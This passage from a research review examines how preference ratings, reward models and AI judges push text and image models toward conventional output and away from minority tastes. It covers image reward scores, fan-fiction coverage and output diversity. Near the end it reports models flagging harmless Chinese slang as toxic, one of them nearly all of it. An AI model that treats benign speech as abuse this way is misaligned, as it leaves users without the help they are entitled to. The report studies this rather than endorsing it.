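An answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) measures how predictable the answer is to a base model. If raters didn't care about familiarity, α would be zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 with another.

They also worked out what such a bias does in training. Suppose a conventional and an unconventional story are equally good, and the starting model writes the conventional one 19 times as often. Training on unbiased ratings would leave those odds unchanged, but training on biased ones raises them to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At α = 0.57 and β = 1, the odds go from 19 to 1 to about 102 to 1. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer and the measurement used the average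 per token.

The per-token figure allows a rough estimate. In a later experiment, the two short stories in a typical pair differed by about 0.4 in average log-probability. Multiplying this difference by 0.57 gives the more predictable story an extra 0.23 units of reward. If the starting model wrote both equally often, training would favour the predictable one by about 1.3 to 1 at β = 1, and by almost 10 to 1 at β = 0.1. More ratings would not remove a bias that raters share, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that such effects persist as preference data grows.

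α may not be all bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and text that is hard to predict is often muddled, so raters may have been right to mark some of it down. Predictability also depends heavily on wording. A romance between two minor characters in plain prose could be more predictable, word by word, than a story about Harry Potter in strange prose. Familiarity also depends on the reader. Someone who has read hundreds of rare-pairing stories knows their conventions well, so a panel of such readers might favor those stories.

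Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, checked how much the ratings matter. They had two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories at each stage of training, and measured how predictable each family's stories were to the other family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% more predictable than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% more predictable. After DPO, the preference stage, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%.

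By this measure, nearly all of the change came before any preference training, and DPO reversed a little of it. If typicality bias in the ratings were the main cause, DPO should have added to the change. By another measure, DPO did move the stories somewhat further, making them more familiar to each family's own final model than the fine-tuned stories were. Ratings could also have had an indirect effect if the sample answers came from preference-trained models. Even so, this experiment is evidence against the claim that raters' preference for the familiar is the main reason assistants write predictably.

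### Leanings that reward models add

A reward model can also exaggerate a slight preference among raters, or learn one they don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature, changing as little else as possible, and had people and models judge which version was better.

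In a sample of the reward models' training data, when just one of two answers used jargon, it was the preferred answer only 54.4% of the time. Yet the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon tests. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The models tended to choose answers with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people tended slightly to reject them (−0.12).

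None of these features is the kind of taste this report is about. But the result weakens any direct inference from an assistant's behaviour to what most people like. For example, if an assistant kept adding sharpness to requests for stained photographs, the cause could be a quirk of the reward model that few raters share.

### Who supplies the ratings

Some preference data comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection of Arena chats. English prompts made up 76.3% of the sample, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese prompts made up 1.8%, while Chinese speakers make up an estimated 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in one conversation.

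Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena ranks what English-speaking early adopters prefer. The figures establish the "English-speaking" part but don't show what else these visitors have in common. The language of a prompt is weak evidence of its writer's hobbies. An English-speaking lichen enthusiast, for example, belongs to the best-represented language group but may be the only lichen enthusiast on the site.

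In the same audit, Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, are about when a Colombian municipality was founded, and they traced these questions to one contributor. SimpleQA isn't preference data, but the case shows that one enthusiast can make a rare interest heavily overrepresented in a small dataset.

A government or company can set up its own arena to reach other people, as the French government did with compar:IA, which collects prompts and votes in French. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that these votes have other weaknesses, since visitors may favour an answer for its style or speed.

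### Whether AI judges disagree less than people

AI judges now supply many of the ratings. If they agree with one another more than people do, replacing people with them would remove some of the disagreement that might reveal minority tastes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. On average, two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time. Seven people, judging 23 pairs, agreed 62.1% of the time.

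The researchers hand-picked the 23 pairs, choosing 21 because the AI judges disagreed on them, which weakens the apparent yes. People agreed 57.6% of the time on those 21. The AI judges agreed only 49.8% of the time on the 11,524 pairs in the full collection where at least a third of the judges took the minority side. Choosing pairs with such split votes largely guarantees that low figure, because when 21 judges split 14 to 7, only 53% of the possible pairs of judges agree. Cao and colleagues note that the human and AI figures also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't settle which group agrees more.

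*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares agreement among people with agreement among AI judges on the same 200 items. Three people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another, and three AI judges' ratings had nearly the same, 0.79. However, the task was to identify the stance a text takes, and judgments about that can be more or less correct in a way that judgments about photographs can't.

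*JudgeProfile*'s findings about why AI judges disagree are more useful. Each judge chose the better of two answers and also compared them on 87 qualities, such as specificity, warmth and originality. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer had more of a quality 85.9% of the time, counting only comparisons where each judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. For one home-workout question, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the better answer, but all of them found the same answer more specific.

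The judges mainly differed in how much weight they gave each quality. One version of Google's Gemma, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who uses a single AI judge therefore applies that judge's priorities to every comparison, and the answer another judge would have preferred loses whenever the two disagree.

Training does not seem to increase judges' preference for predictable writing by much. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models which of two stories was better, training raised the preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point on their best estimates, although they could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. But when asked which text was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic test that both base models had passed, and one preferred a scrambled version of a story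 to the original 87% of the time. A developer who uses a small model to reward creativity, hoping to protect unusual writing, could end up rewarding incoherent text.

### Does any dataset record a taste?

Infinity-Chat reports the nationality, age, ethnicity, education and sex of its 2,296 raters. The team that ran the five-country survey later collected the Community Alignment dataset, which balances its raters by age, gender and ethnicity. The Arena collection labels the language of each conversation. None of these descriptions includes hobbies, aesthetics, kinds of relationship or membership of subcultures.

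Researchers therefore can't use these labels to check whether fan-fiction writers rate stories differently from other people, or whether reward models predict those writers' ratings less accurately. Findings about countries don't fill this gap, because a disagreement between Brazilians and Italians over religion doesn't show how either group would rate a photograph on expired film. At this step, the claim that pooled ratings erode subcultures is an inference from the mathematics and from findings about larger groups.

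Asking raters about their hobbies would be of limited help. If one person in 10,000 collects stained photographs, the expected number of collectors is 0.2 among Infinity-Chat's raters and one or two in a survey of 15,000 people. Those collectors would also need something more relevant to judge than car adverts. Developers may also discard items on which a few devotees cause a split, as happened with contested pairs in the image dataset HPSv3.

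Community Alignment partly makes up for the missing labels. It has 233,319 comparisons, with many conversations from the same raters, and written explanations for 44% of the choices. Researchers could look for people who consistently prefer an unusual kind of answer, or who mention a taste when explaining a choice. For rare tastes, recruiting devotees would be more direct. For instance, fan-fiction writers and a general panel could rate the same stories, and researchers could then test how well a reward model trained on the panel's ratings predicts the writers' choices.

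## Experiments on image models asked for unconventional styles

Image models allow a more direct test than text ratings do, because a user can request an unconventional style and anyone can see whether the picture has it. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested both image generators and the reward models that score images.

The researchers started with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four traits at random from a list of 12, which included lighting, colour and detail. A language model then rewrote the caption to describe a picture at what the rating guidelines of an earlier project, VisionReward, treat as the bad end of each trait, such as dim, blurred, clashing or sad. The generators made one picture from each plain caption and one from its rewrite.

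### How reward models score the requested picture

Image reward models score a picture together with a caption, but they often fail to give a gloomy picture the highest score even when the caption asks for gloom. One rewritten caption asked for a noisy, low-quality picture with poor lighting. HPSv3, a reward model released in 2025, scored the picture that matched this caption at 0.17 and the clean picture at 11.56.

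For the full comparison, an AI judge chose the picture in each pair that better fitted the rewritten caption, and the researchers dropped ties. The table shows how often each model gave the judge's choice the higher score. Random guessing would match the judge half the time.

| Model | Starting point | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | no preference training | 91.3% |
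| PickScore | CLIP | 85.1% |
| HPS | CLIP | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 76.2% |
| MPS | CLIP | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP are general models that match pictures to text, and most of these reward models are versions of them trained further on people's choices. The table is therefore close to a before-and-after comparison, and every reward model built on BLIP or CLIP did worse than its general counterpart. HPSv3 did worst of all, but the table doesn't include its starting point, Qwen2-VL.

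BLIP-L and CLIP-L agreed with the AI judge more than 90% of the time, which reduces the concern about relying on it. But the other accuracy measures that Guo and colleagues report suggest that the judge chose the picture from the rewritten caption in nearly every pair, so a model that simply favoured strange pictures would also have scored well. The test is therefore good evidence that HPSv3 usually scores the conventional picture higher, but weaker evidence that BLIP-L understands the captions.

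### How HPSv3's data lost their disagreements

Guo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way HPSv3's developers selected raters and ratings. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report that twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. To be hired, a rater had to match the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Someone who agrees with those answers 90% of the time would pass in 96% of attempts, while someone who agrees 70% of the time would pass in only 24%. This test needn't exclude people who love stained photographs, since they may agree with the artists about everything else. Artists may also be more open to odd pictures than the public is.

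The next step disadvantages minority tastes more. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair, and the developers kept only pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95. This score differs from the share of raters who agreed. For example, a pair on which eight of nine agreed scored 0.98.

Suppose 30% of raters prefer a stained photograph to a clean one, nine raters judge each pair, and a filter keeps a pair only if at least eight of them agree. The filter keeps about 20% of such pairs, and the clean photograph wins 99.8% of those. This hides the large minority from the reward model, because a 70/30 split looks nearly unanimous in the remaining data. If only one rater in 20 prefers the stained photograph, the filter keeps about 93% of such pairs, and the clean photograph wins practically all of them.

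Ma and colleagues filtered the data to remove careless and mistaken ratings, but only about 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs went through the filter. A model trained on hand-picked examples selected another 250,000. The remaining 620,000 came from random samples of two older datasets and from choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made among their own pictures. Some rare preferences could have survived in this last group, although majority preferences would still outnumber them.

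Two other decisions worked against unconventional pictures. The real photographs in the dataset were the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic scoring model, so fogged and stained ones were unlikely to be included. Raters were also told not to "only consider the text and image correlation" but to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well. A reward model trained on such judgements can end up giving high scores to polished images that don't match their captions.

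Nobody has shown how much each decision contributed. Ma and colleagues trained versions of their model on three other datasets, but they tested those versions only on how well they predicted people's choices. Testing them on Guo and colleagues' pairs would help separate the effect of the data from that of the model's design.

### What happens to the generators

A biased reward model matters to users only if it changes the pictures they get. Guo and colleagues compared image generators with and without aesthetic training in three model families. In the table below, "fits better" is the share of captions for which the judge found that the picture made from the rewritten caption matched that caption better than the picture made from the plain caption did. The last two columns use HPSv3 to measure conventional polish, scoring both pictures against the plain caption.

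| Generator | Fits better | Polish, plain caption | Polish, rewritten caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 36.3% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | 59.7% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground | 58.0% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| SD3.5M | 70.7% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | 72.3% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | 68.7% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
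| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained with reinforcement learning for aesthetics, shows the largest loss in ability to produce unconventional styles. When the caption asked for an ugly picture, its polish score fell by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev. Playground's images also matched the rewritten captions less often than those from SDXL, which the study treats as Playground's base model. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

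The SD3.5M family gives the cleanest comparison because two of its versions had the same kind of training with different rewards. One reward, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains what the caption asked for, and the other, PickScore, predicts what people like. On the rewritten captions, training on GenEval didn't change the pictures' polish, while training on PickScore raised it from 6.5 to 10.7. The share of better-fitting pictures fell by only two points with PickScore, which could easily be chance. With PickScore, the pictures became prettier than the user had asked for, but most still moved in the requested direction.

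Preference training did not always make models worse at unconventional styles. PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev, and Flux Krea, also preference-trained, did best in its family. Guo and colleagues suggest that Flux Krea did well because it started from a rawer version of the model, had lighter training, or aimed at something other than a general taste. Krea's team had argued that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that satisfies nobody. If Flux Krea did well because it aimed at a different taste, whose preferences developers use matters more than whether they use preferences.

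A generator that doesn't follow the caption could just be unable to make such a picture. To check this, the researchers gave Flux Krea and DanceFlux unconventional pictures made by Nano Banana, Google's image model, to edit, along with the rewritten caption. Even with these examples to work from, both generators made the pictures more conventional. The polish score rose by 2.2 points with Flux Krea and 3.1 with DanceFlux.

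### Sad faces and anti-war pictures

The rewritten captions change several traits at once, so it is hard to tell which ones lower a reward model's score. For a narrower test, Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to make pictures of happy faces and then change only the expression to sadness, anger or fear. They gave the reward models captions specifying the negative emotion and checked which face scored higher.

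| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 scored the happy face higher in most cases, even when the caption specified something else. Among the generators, DanceFlux showed a similar pattern relative to Flux Dev. On a BLIP-based scale, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for angry faces, 0.36 for sad faces and 0.61 for happy faces, while Flux Dev scored 0.51, 0.48 and 0.50.

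Although sadness is not itself a minority taste, plenty of subcultures build their art on it, and a goth illustrator who asks for a grieving face does not want a smiling one. In another example, DanceFlux responded to a prompt for a picture of the horror of war with a clean image that felt inappropriately warm. HPSv3 scored this image 15.0, higher than the pictures from the four other generators. The researchers judged the critical force of such pictures by eye because, in their view, it can't be measured objectively, so these examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

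### Real photographs and paintings

Some of the traits in the rewritten captions are hard to see as anyone's taste. They come from a list of things raters should mark down, combined at random, and a few describe broken objects or warped scenery. A collector of expired film wants particular flaws, such as light leaks and colour shifts, but would dislike a bicycle with a missing wheel as much as anyone else would. A generator that doesn't follow such captions may just be avoiding plain errors.

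Deliberately unconventional photographs by professionals avoid this difficulty. Guo and colleagues assembled a set of them, and HPSv3 gave them low scores, below those of many AI generators. An accurate predictor of average taste might do the same, since most people probably like these photographs less. The harm comes from using the score as a training target, because that rewards a generator for avoiding this kind of picture.

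Famous paintings also score low. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, whereas Nano Banana's pictures from plain captions averaged 12.1. About 10,000 paintings from the art dataset LAPIS scored well below AI-generated images, and some reward models ranked them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a reward model fitted to Parisian taste in the 1860s would have marked down Manet's *Olympia*. But the LAPIS paintings cover many styles, including conventional ones. If nearly all paintings score low, the reason may be that the reward models learned mainly from AI-generated pictures and photographs.

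Comparing paintings with one another avoids this problem. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, using the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an older model that scores pictures from 1 to 10 without seeing a caption. They ran it on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and counted how many reached 6.5, a common threshold for a high-quality image.

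| Works | Number | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
| Edouard Cortès, painter of Paris streets | 214 | 208 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |

The predictor can give conventional paintings high scores, so its low scores for abstract art don't reflect a bias against paintings in general. Scores also vary with the culture the art comes from. Of 6,191 images in the Metropolitan Museum's department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, none reached 6, although many of these show three-dimensional objects, which the predictor scores low whatever their origin.

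### Ratings that act before training

Developers have used the LAION predictor to choose training pictures. Stability AI, for example, trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on a collection that the predictor had filtered. Ratings can therefore shape a generator before any preference training. A researcher who compared the base model with the preference-trained one would wrongly attribute that part of the effect to the training text and pictures rather than to the ratings.

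The ratings in this case weren't the majority's either. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed how Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor from three sets of scored images:

- 255,530 photographs from an English-language competition site, with about 210 ratings each;
- 146,372 AI-generated pictures that 294 enthusiasts rated, with the 50 most active supplying 87% of the ratings;
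- 26,730 pictures that 18 volunteers rated.

In the last two sets, the typical picture had one rating. The documentation for the AI-generated set warns that its raters' taste will lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Schuhmann chose the weights for the three sets by judging the results himself. A small subculture of AI hobbyists thus had far more influence on a widely used standard than its size warrants, while people with other rare tastes had almost none.

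The photography site's data also support the worry about discarding disagreement. The original compilers found that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional, for example in technique. They published the full spread of votes for each picture, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages. A photograph that a fifth of voters scored 9 and the rest scored 4 therefore had the same training score as one that everybody scored 5.

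Aesthetic filtering narrowed the range of styles but gave a larger share of the remaining pictures to small creators who worked in the favoured ones. Pictures that scored 6.5 or more came more often than those in the wider collection from sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px.

### From raters to reward models to pictures

None of these experiments traces a single preference from the people who hold it to the images a model generates. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, come closest. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though two of the four were real photographs. Each participant later rated how attractive the faces were.

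Among the real photographs, participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial features, one at a time, in 100 photographs and scored the results with five preference-trained reward models. In four of them, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature did, at 0.49 to 0.68. CLIP and the LAION predictor showed no such pattern. The fifth reward model, ImageReward, was the exception, at 0.30. Its raters were told to judge images on fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the text, so the wording of the instructions may explain part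 of the difference, as it did among the participants.

In the last step, the researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model rated the attractiveness of the results at 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then kept the request the same and searched for versions of the pictures that HPSv2.1 scored higher. After 20 rounds, the average attractiveness rating was 0.87. For a second generator, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. This search is not preference training, and it has no KL penalty to limit it. However, training two other generators on reward models also produced more attractive faces, which were younger and more often female.

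The cause here does seem to be what most raters like. Many people like attractive faces, reward models learn that preference, and it can override a clear request for a plain one. Few people prefer plain faces aesthetically, but a portrait artist or a novelist illustrating an ordinary character would be worse off without them.

### Polished defaults and explicit requests

Guo and colleagues accept that a pleasing default is reasonable for users who haven't stated a taste, but they object to it for users who have. In theory, stating a taste should protect it, but the image experiments show how that protection fails when raters value beauty alongside the request, whether or not they were instructed to.

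On plain captions, Nano Banana's pictures were about as polished as Flux Dev's, scoring 12.1 against 12.2. On rewritten captions, its polish score fell to 2.7 while Flux Dev's stayed at 9.1, and the judge found that 99% of Nano Banana's pictures fitted the request better. A model can therefore please most users with a conventionally attractive default and still make an ugly picture for someone who wants one.

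The test doesn't show whether Google achieved this through lighter aesthetic training, better training on instructions, or a better grasp of language. Rewarding a generator for following instructions improved the SD3.5M family's result only from 70.7% to 72.3%, so that alone may not be enough. Users of other generators can partly work around the problem with negative guidance, which lets them list what the picture should avoid. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) develops one such method. Nano Banana's success is also limited to broad traits that a caption can spell out. It doesn't show that the model knows the conventions of a small photographic scene, and it doesn't help people who have never thought to ask for a stained print.

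Guo and colleagues expect users to adapt when an image generator keeps overriding their requests. They call this reversed alignment, in which developers align the model with an average taste and the model then aligns its users with the same taste. A photographer who asks for fog and gets clear skies three times in a row might settle for clear skies, switch to Nano Banana, or go back to her camera. The experiments tested only models, so they can't show which of these options people choose, or whether someone who settles for the polished picture comes to like it.

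## Experiments on the range of what assistants write and recommend

The image experiments mostly tested explicit requests. To find out whether assistants ignore rare tastes by default, researchers have given them open-ended requests and compared the range of the answers with human writing, other models' answers, and records of what people listen to, watch and read.

### Fan fiction that models don't reach

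Yang and colleagues gave five open models the instruction "Write a Harry Potter fanfiction story in 200 to 250 words". They compared the results with human passages of the same length, drawn from a pool of 4,435 on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They counted a human passage as covered if at least one model story was within a set distance of it. That distance was the typical distance between a human passage and its 15th-nearest human neighbour.

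The paper illustrates the count with uses for a rope. The human answers are "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". The model's answers are "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's first answer covers both lasso answers and its second covers the swing, but nothing matches the belt, so coverage is three out of four. The lash resembles none of the human answers. This doesn't lower coverage, but it does lower a second measure, the share of model answers that fall within the human range, to two out of three.

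The full study used the fan fiction, this rope task, and a task that asks for ten unrelated words. The table's last column shows how much of the human reference sample a second human sample of the same size covered.

| Task | Coverage by models | Coverage by people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35.2% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 38.6% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 46.7% | 88.5% |

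Raising the randomness of the models' output increased fan-fiction coverage from 39.9% to 53.4%, and the best single result was 55.3%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Pooling the output of several models didn't close the gap either, because each extra model mostly covered the same passages as the others. A fan who finds one of these assistants too conventional would therefore gain little by switching to another.

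The size of the gap depends on how close a match has to be to count. The models covered 36% as many fan-fiction passages as people did under a stricter distance, and 70% as many under a looser one. They covered less than people did at every distance Yang and colleagues tried.

Yang and colleagues ranked the human texts from central, with many similar texts around them, to peripheral, with few. Both people and models covered fewer of the peripheral texts, but the gap between models and people was widest for those texts. Only 3.4% of the models' stories lay outside the range of the reference sample, compared with 10.1% of the passages in the second human sample.

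To see what the models missed, the researchers examined one run of the model with the highest coverage. That run reached 1,085 passages and missed 915. The passages it reached were 30 percentage points more likely to name a character from the Harry Potter books and 20 points more likely to name a place from them. They also had more dialogue. The missed passages more often included characters from outside the books and used more sentence fragments.

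Romance was about equally common in the passages the model missed and those it reached. Relationships between two men, a staple of fan fiction, were three percentage points more common in the missed passages, a difference small enough to be chance. Relationships between a man and a woman were six points more common in the passages the model reached. This is only weak evidence that models leave out particular kinds of relationship, and the study didn't measure how rare each pairing was.

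Coverage may also overstate how well the models do. Two people and two AI judges compared pairs of neighbouring texts. When a model had covered a fan-fiction passage, the model's nearest story clearly matched the passage's style 43% of the time and its relationships 40% of the time. For a passage and its nearest human-written neighbour, the figures were 70% and 57%. A story can therefore count as a match because it shares a theme, but lack the voice or pairing the reader wanted.

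People wrote their passages for an archive whose readers already know the characters, whereas the models received only a request for a complete story. This difference works in the other direction and may explain some of the fragments and missing names. Giving fan-fiction writers the same instruction as the models would show how much it explains. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether ratings caused the gap.

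### How alike different models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues compared models with one another instead of with people. They took 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, the dataset whose ratings an earlier section described, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They reported 25 of the models in detail. To measure how similar the answers were in meaning, they compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

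When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Some of these answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

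The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this and two other central results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They gave the request to 15 newer models and also analysed answers from 43 of the models in the original project.

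The answers did not fall into the two groups. In the newer models' answers, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with some using both. In the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river, and a thief (4.5%) was more common than weaving (3.3%). The rest used many different rare metaphors.

This correction is hardly reassuring for someone who wants an unusual metaphor, since one dominant answer is narrower than two equally common ones. Of the 37 metaphors that the newer models used, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several options. Among the answers that offered just one, 85.1% used a river. Whether a user sees the rarer ideas may therefore depend on whether the assistant gives a list.

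The criticism of the comparison baseline matters more. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

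In the original project, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so models do repeat ideas, but the original baseline made the effect look larger than it is. The evidence that models repeat one another is also less extreme than it sounds. The 50 most similar answers to a request, as picked by Jiang and colleagues, came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would have been one if each model's answers had been distinctive, and about 22 if the models had been indistinguishable.

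Neither team had a usable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three requests but dropped them, suspecting that language models had written most of them. The fan-fiction study is therefore better evidence that models write within a narrow range, even though its texts were produced in different ways.

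Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier version of the paper, in which Jiang and colleagues described "just two primary clusters" and called for solutions "at the model training level". In the current version, Jiang and colleagues refer to two visually prominent regions on the plot, acknowledge that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and present changes to training as one part of a broader approach. They leave the causes of the similarity to future research. Rewording the request also increased measured variety in the re-analysis, so some of the sameness reflects how the models write by default, not a limit on what they can write.

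Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, found similar concentration when they asked three models in ten languages for the greatest, most famous or most influential figure in each of 15 fields. In every field, one person appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers, and Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of those about computer scientists. However, asking who is most famous invites the standard answer. The names varied more for poets and writers, where tastes and languages differ more.

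### What preference training adds

An early paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), compared the same model before and after preference training, which none of these studies does. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarize it, RLHF reduced the variety of a model's output relative to supervised fine-tuning. This comparison isolates the effect of the preference stage but doesn't measure any variety the model lost before that stage.

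The study of Olmo 3 by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras covers both fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that remained after fine-tuning in the version trained on reasoning traces, and more than a third in the version trained on broader data.

These results agree with Kirk and colleagues that preference training makes output less varied. They also show that its effect depends heavily on the training before it. In both versions, fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did. DPO still removed enough in the second version to reject the idea that ratings don't matter, while the first version shows that earlier training can leave little variety for them to remove. Ratings may also have acted indirectly, through sample answers from preference-trained models.

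Less varied output does not necessarily mean a loss of minority tastes. Some of the variety in base models' output comes from rambling or changing the subject, which gives a fan-fiction reader nothing to enjoy. A model could also lose half its variety in wording and still write about every character pairing it covered before.

Running Yang and colleagues' coverage test on each published stage of Olmo 3 would address this. If the base model already missed the peripheral passages, the training text would be the more likely cause. If coverage of those passages fell at the DPO stage, the cause would be the ratings or the AI judges that supplied them. The share of stories inside the human range would help show whether any extra variety in the base model resembled what fans write or was incoherent.

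### Understanding a subculture's slang

An assistant can't serve a subculture well if it doesn't understand how its members write. In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs understand Chouxiang, a form of Chinese internet slang. It emerged around 2015, partly to vent and evade censorship, and young people now use it widely for jokes and everyday talk. Writers replace characters with others that sound alike, split a character into its parts, or use emojis for their sound, shape or meaning. A brain emoji, for example, can stand for cleverness.

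The test has 1,099 items, and the researchers ran 14 models on six tasks. The first result column below shows the share of available points earned for translating the slang into standard Chinese. The next two show the share of correct answers when choosing the slang's meaning from a list and when choosing the expression that best fits a conversation.

The last column shows how often each model labelled harmless slang as toxic. The three toxicity scores that Lin and colleagues publish for each model imply this rate, though they don't report it directly. The scores are consistent with about 45% of the items being toxic.

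| Model | Translation | Choosing the meaning | Fitting a conversation | Harmless items labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 45% | 94% | 78% | about 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49% | 75% | 53% | about 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 82% | 56% | about 38% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40% | 83% | 67% | about 48% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 63% | 50% | about 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14% | 49% | 34% | about 97% |

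The best models could usually pick the right meaning from a list, but scored less than half the available points when they had to translate unaided. DeepSeek-V3.2 translated best, but it also judged the translations, so its lead calls for some caution, although its judgments closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 150. The models also struggled to identify why someone had written an item, and the best score was 32% with seven or eight possible purposes, such as joking or urging.

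The false alarms are the result most relevant to discouragement. GPT-5.2 called more than a third of the items toxic that annotators familiar with the culture had labelled harmless, and Qwen3-4B called almost everything toxic. A model that mistakes a joke for abuse could answer a fan of the slang with a warning, but the models only had to label items, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in conversation.

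Lin and colleagues suspect that models became more sensitive to toxicity in this slang because earlier research treated it mainly as disguised abuse. They didn't test that explanation or compare models before and after preference training. Translation scores rose from 4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 40% for the largest, which suggests that limited knowledge and ability explain much of the poor performance. Raters' dislike of the slang would not explain why small models fail to decode it.

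Chouxiang is also an easy case in one respect, because many people write it. A fandom with a few hundred members produces far less text for a model to learn from.

### How older recommenders treat niche tastes

The worry about how recommendations affect minority tastes is older than chatbots. Music and film services have long used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories liked. An obscure album has few listeners, so the system has little data for matching it to new ones. This produces popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than a user's own taste warrants.

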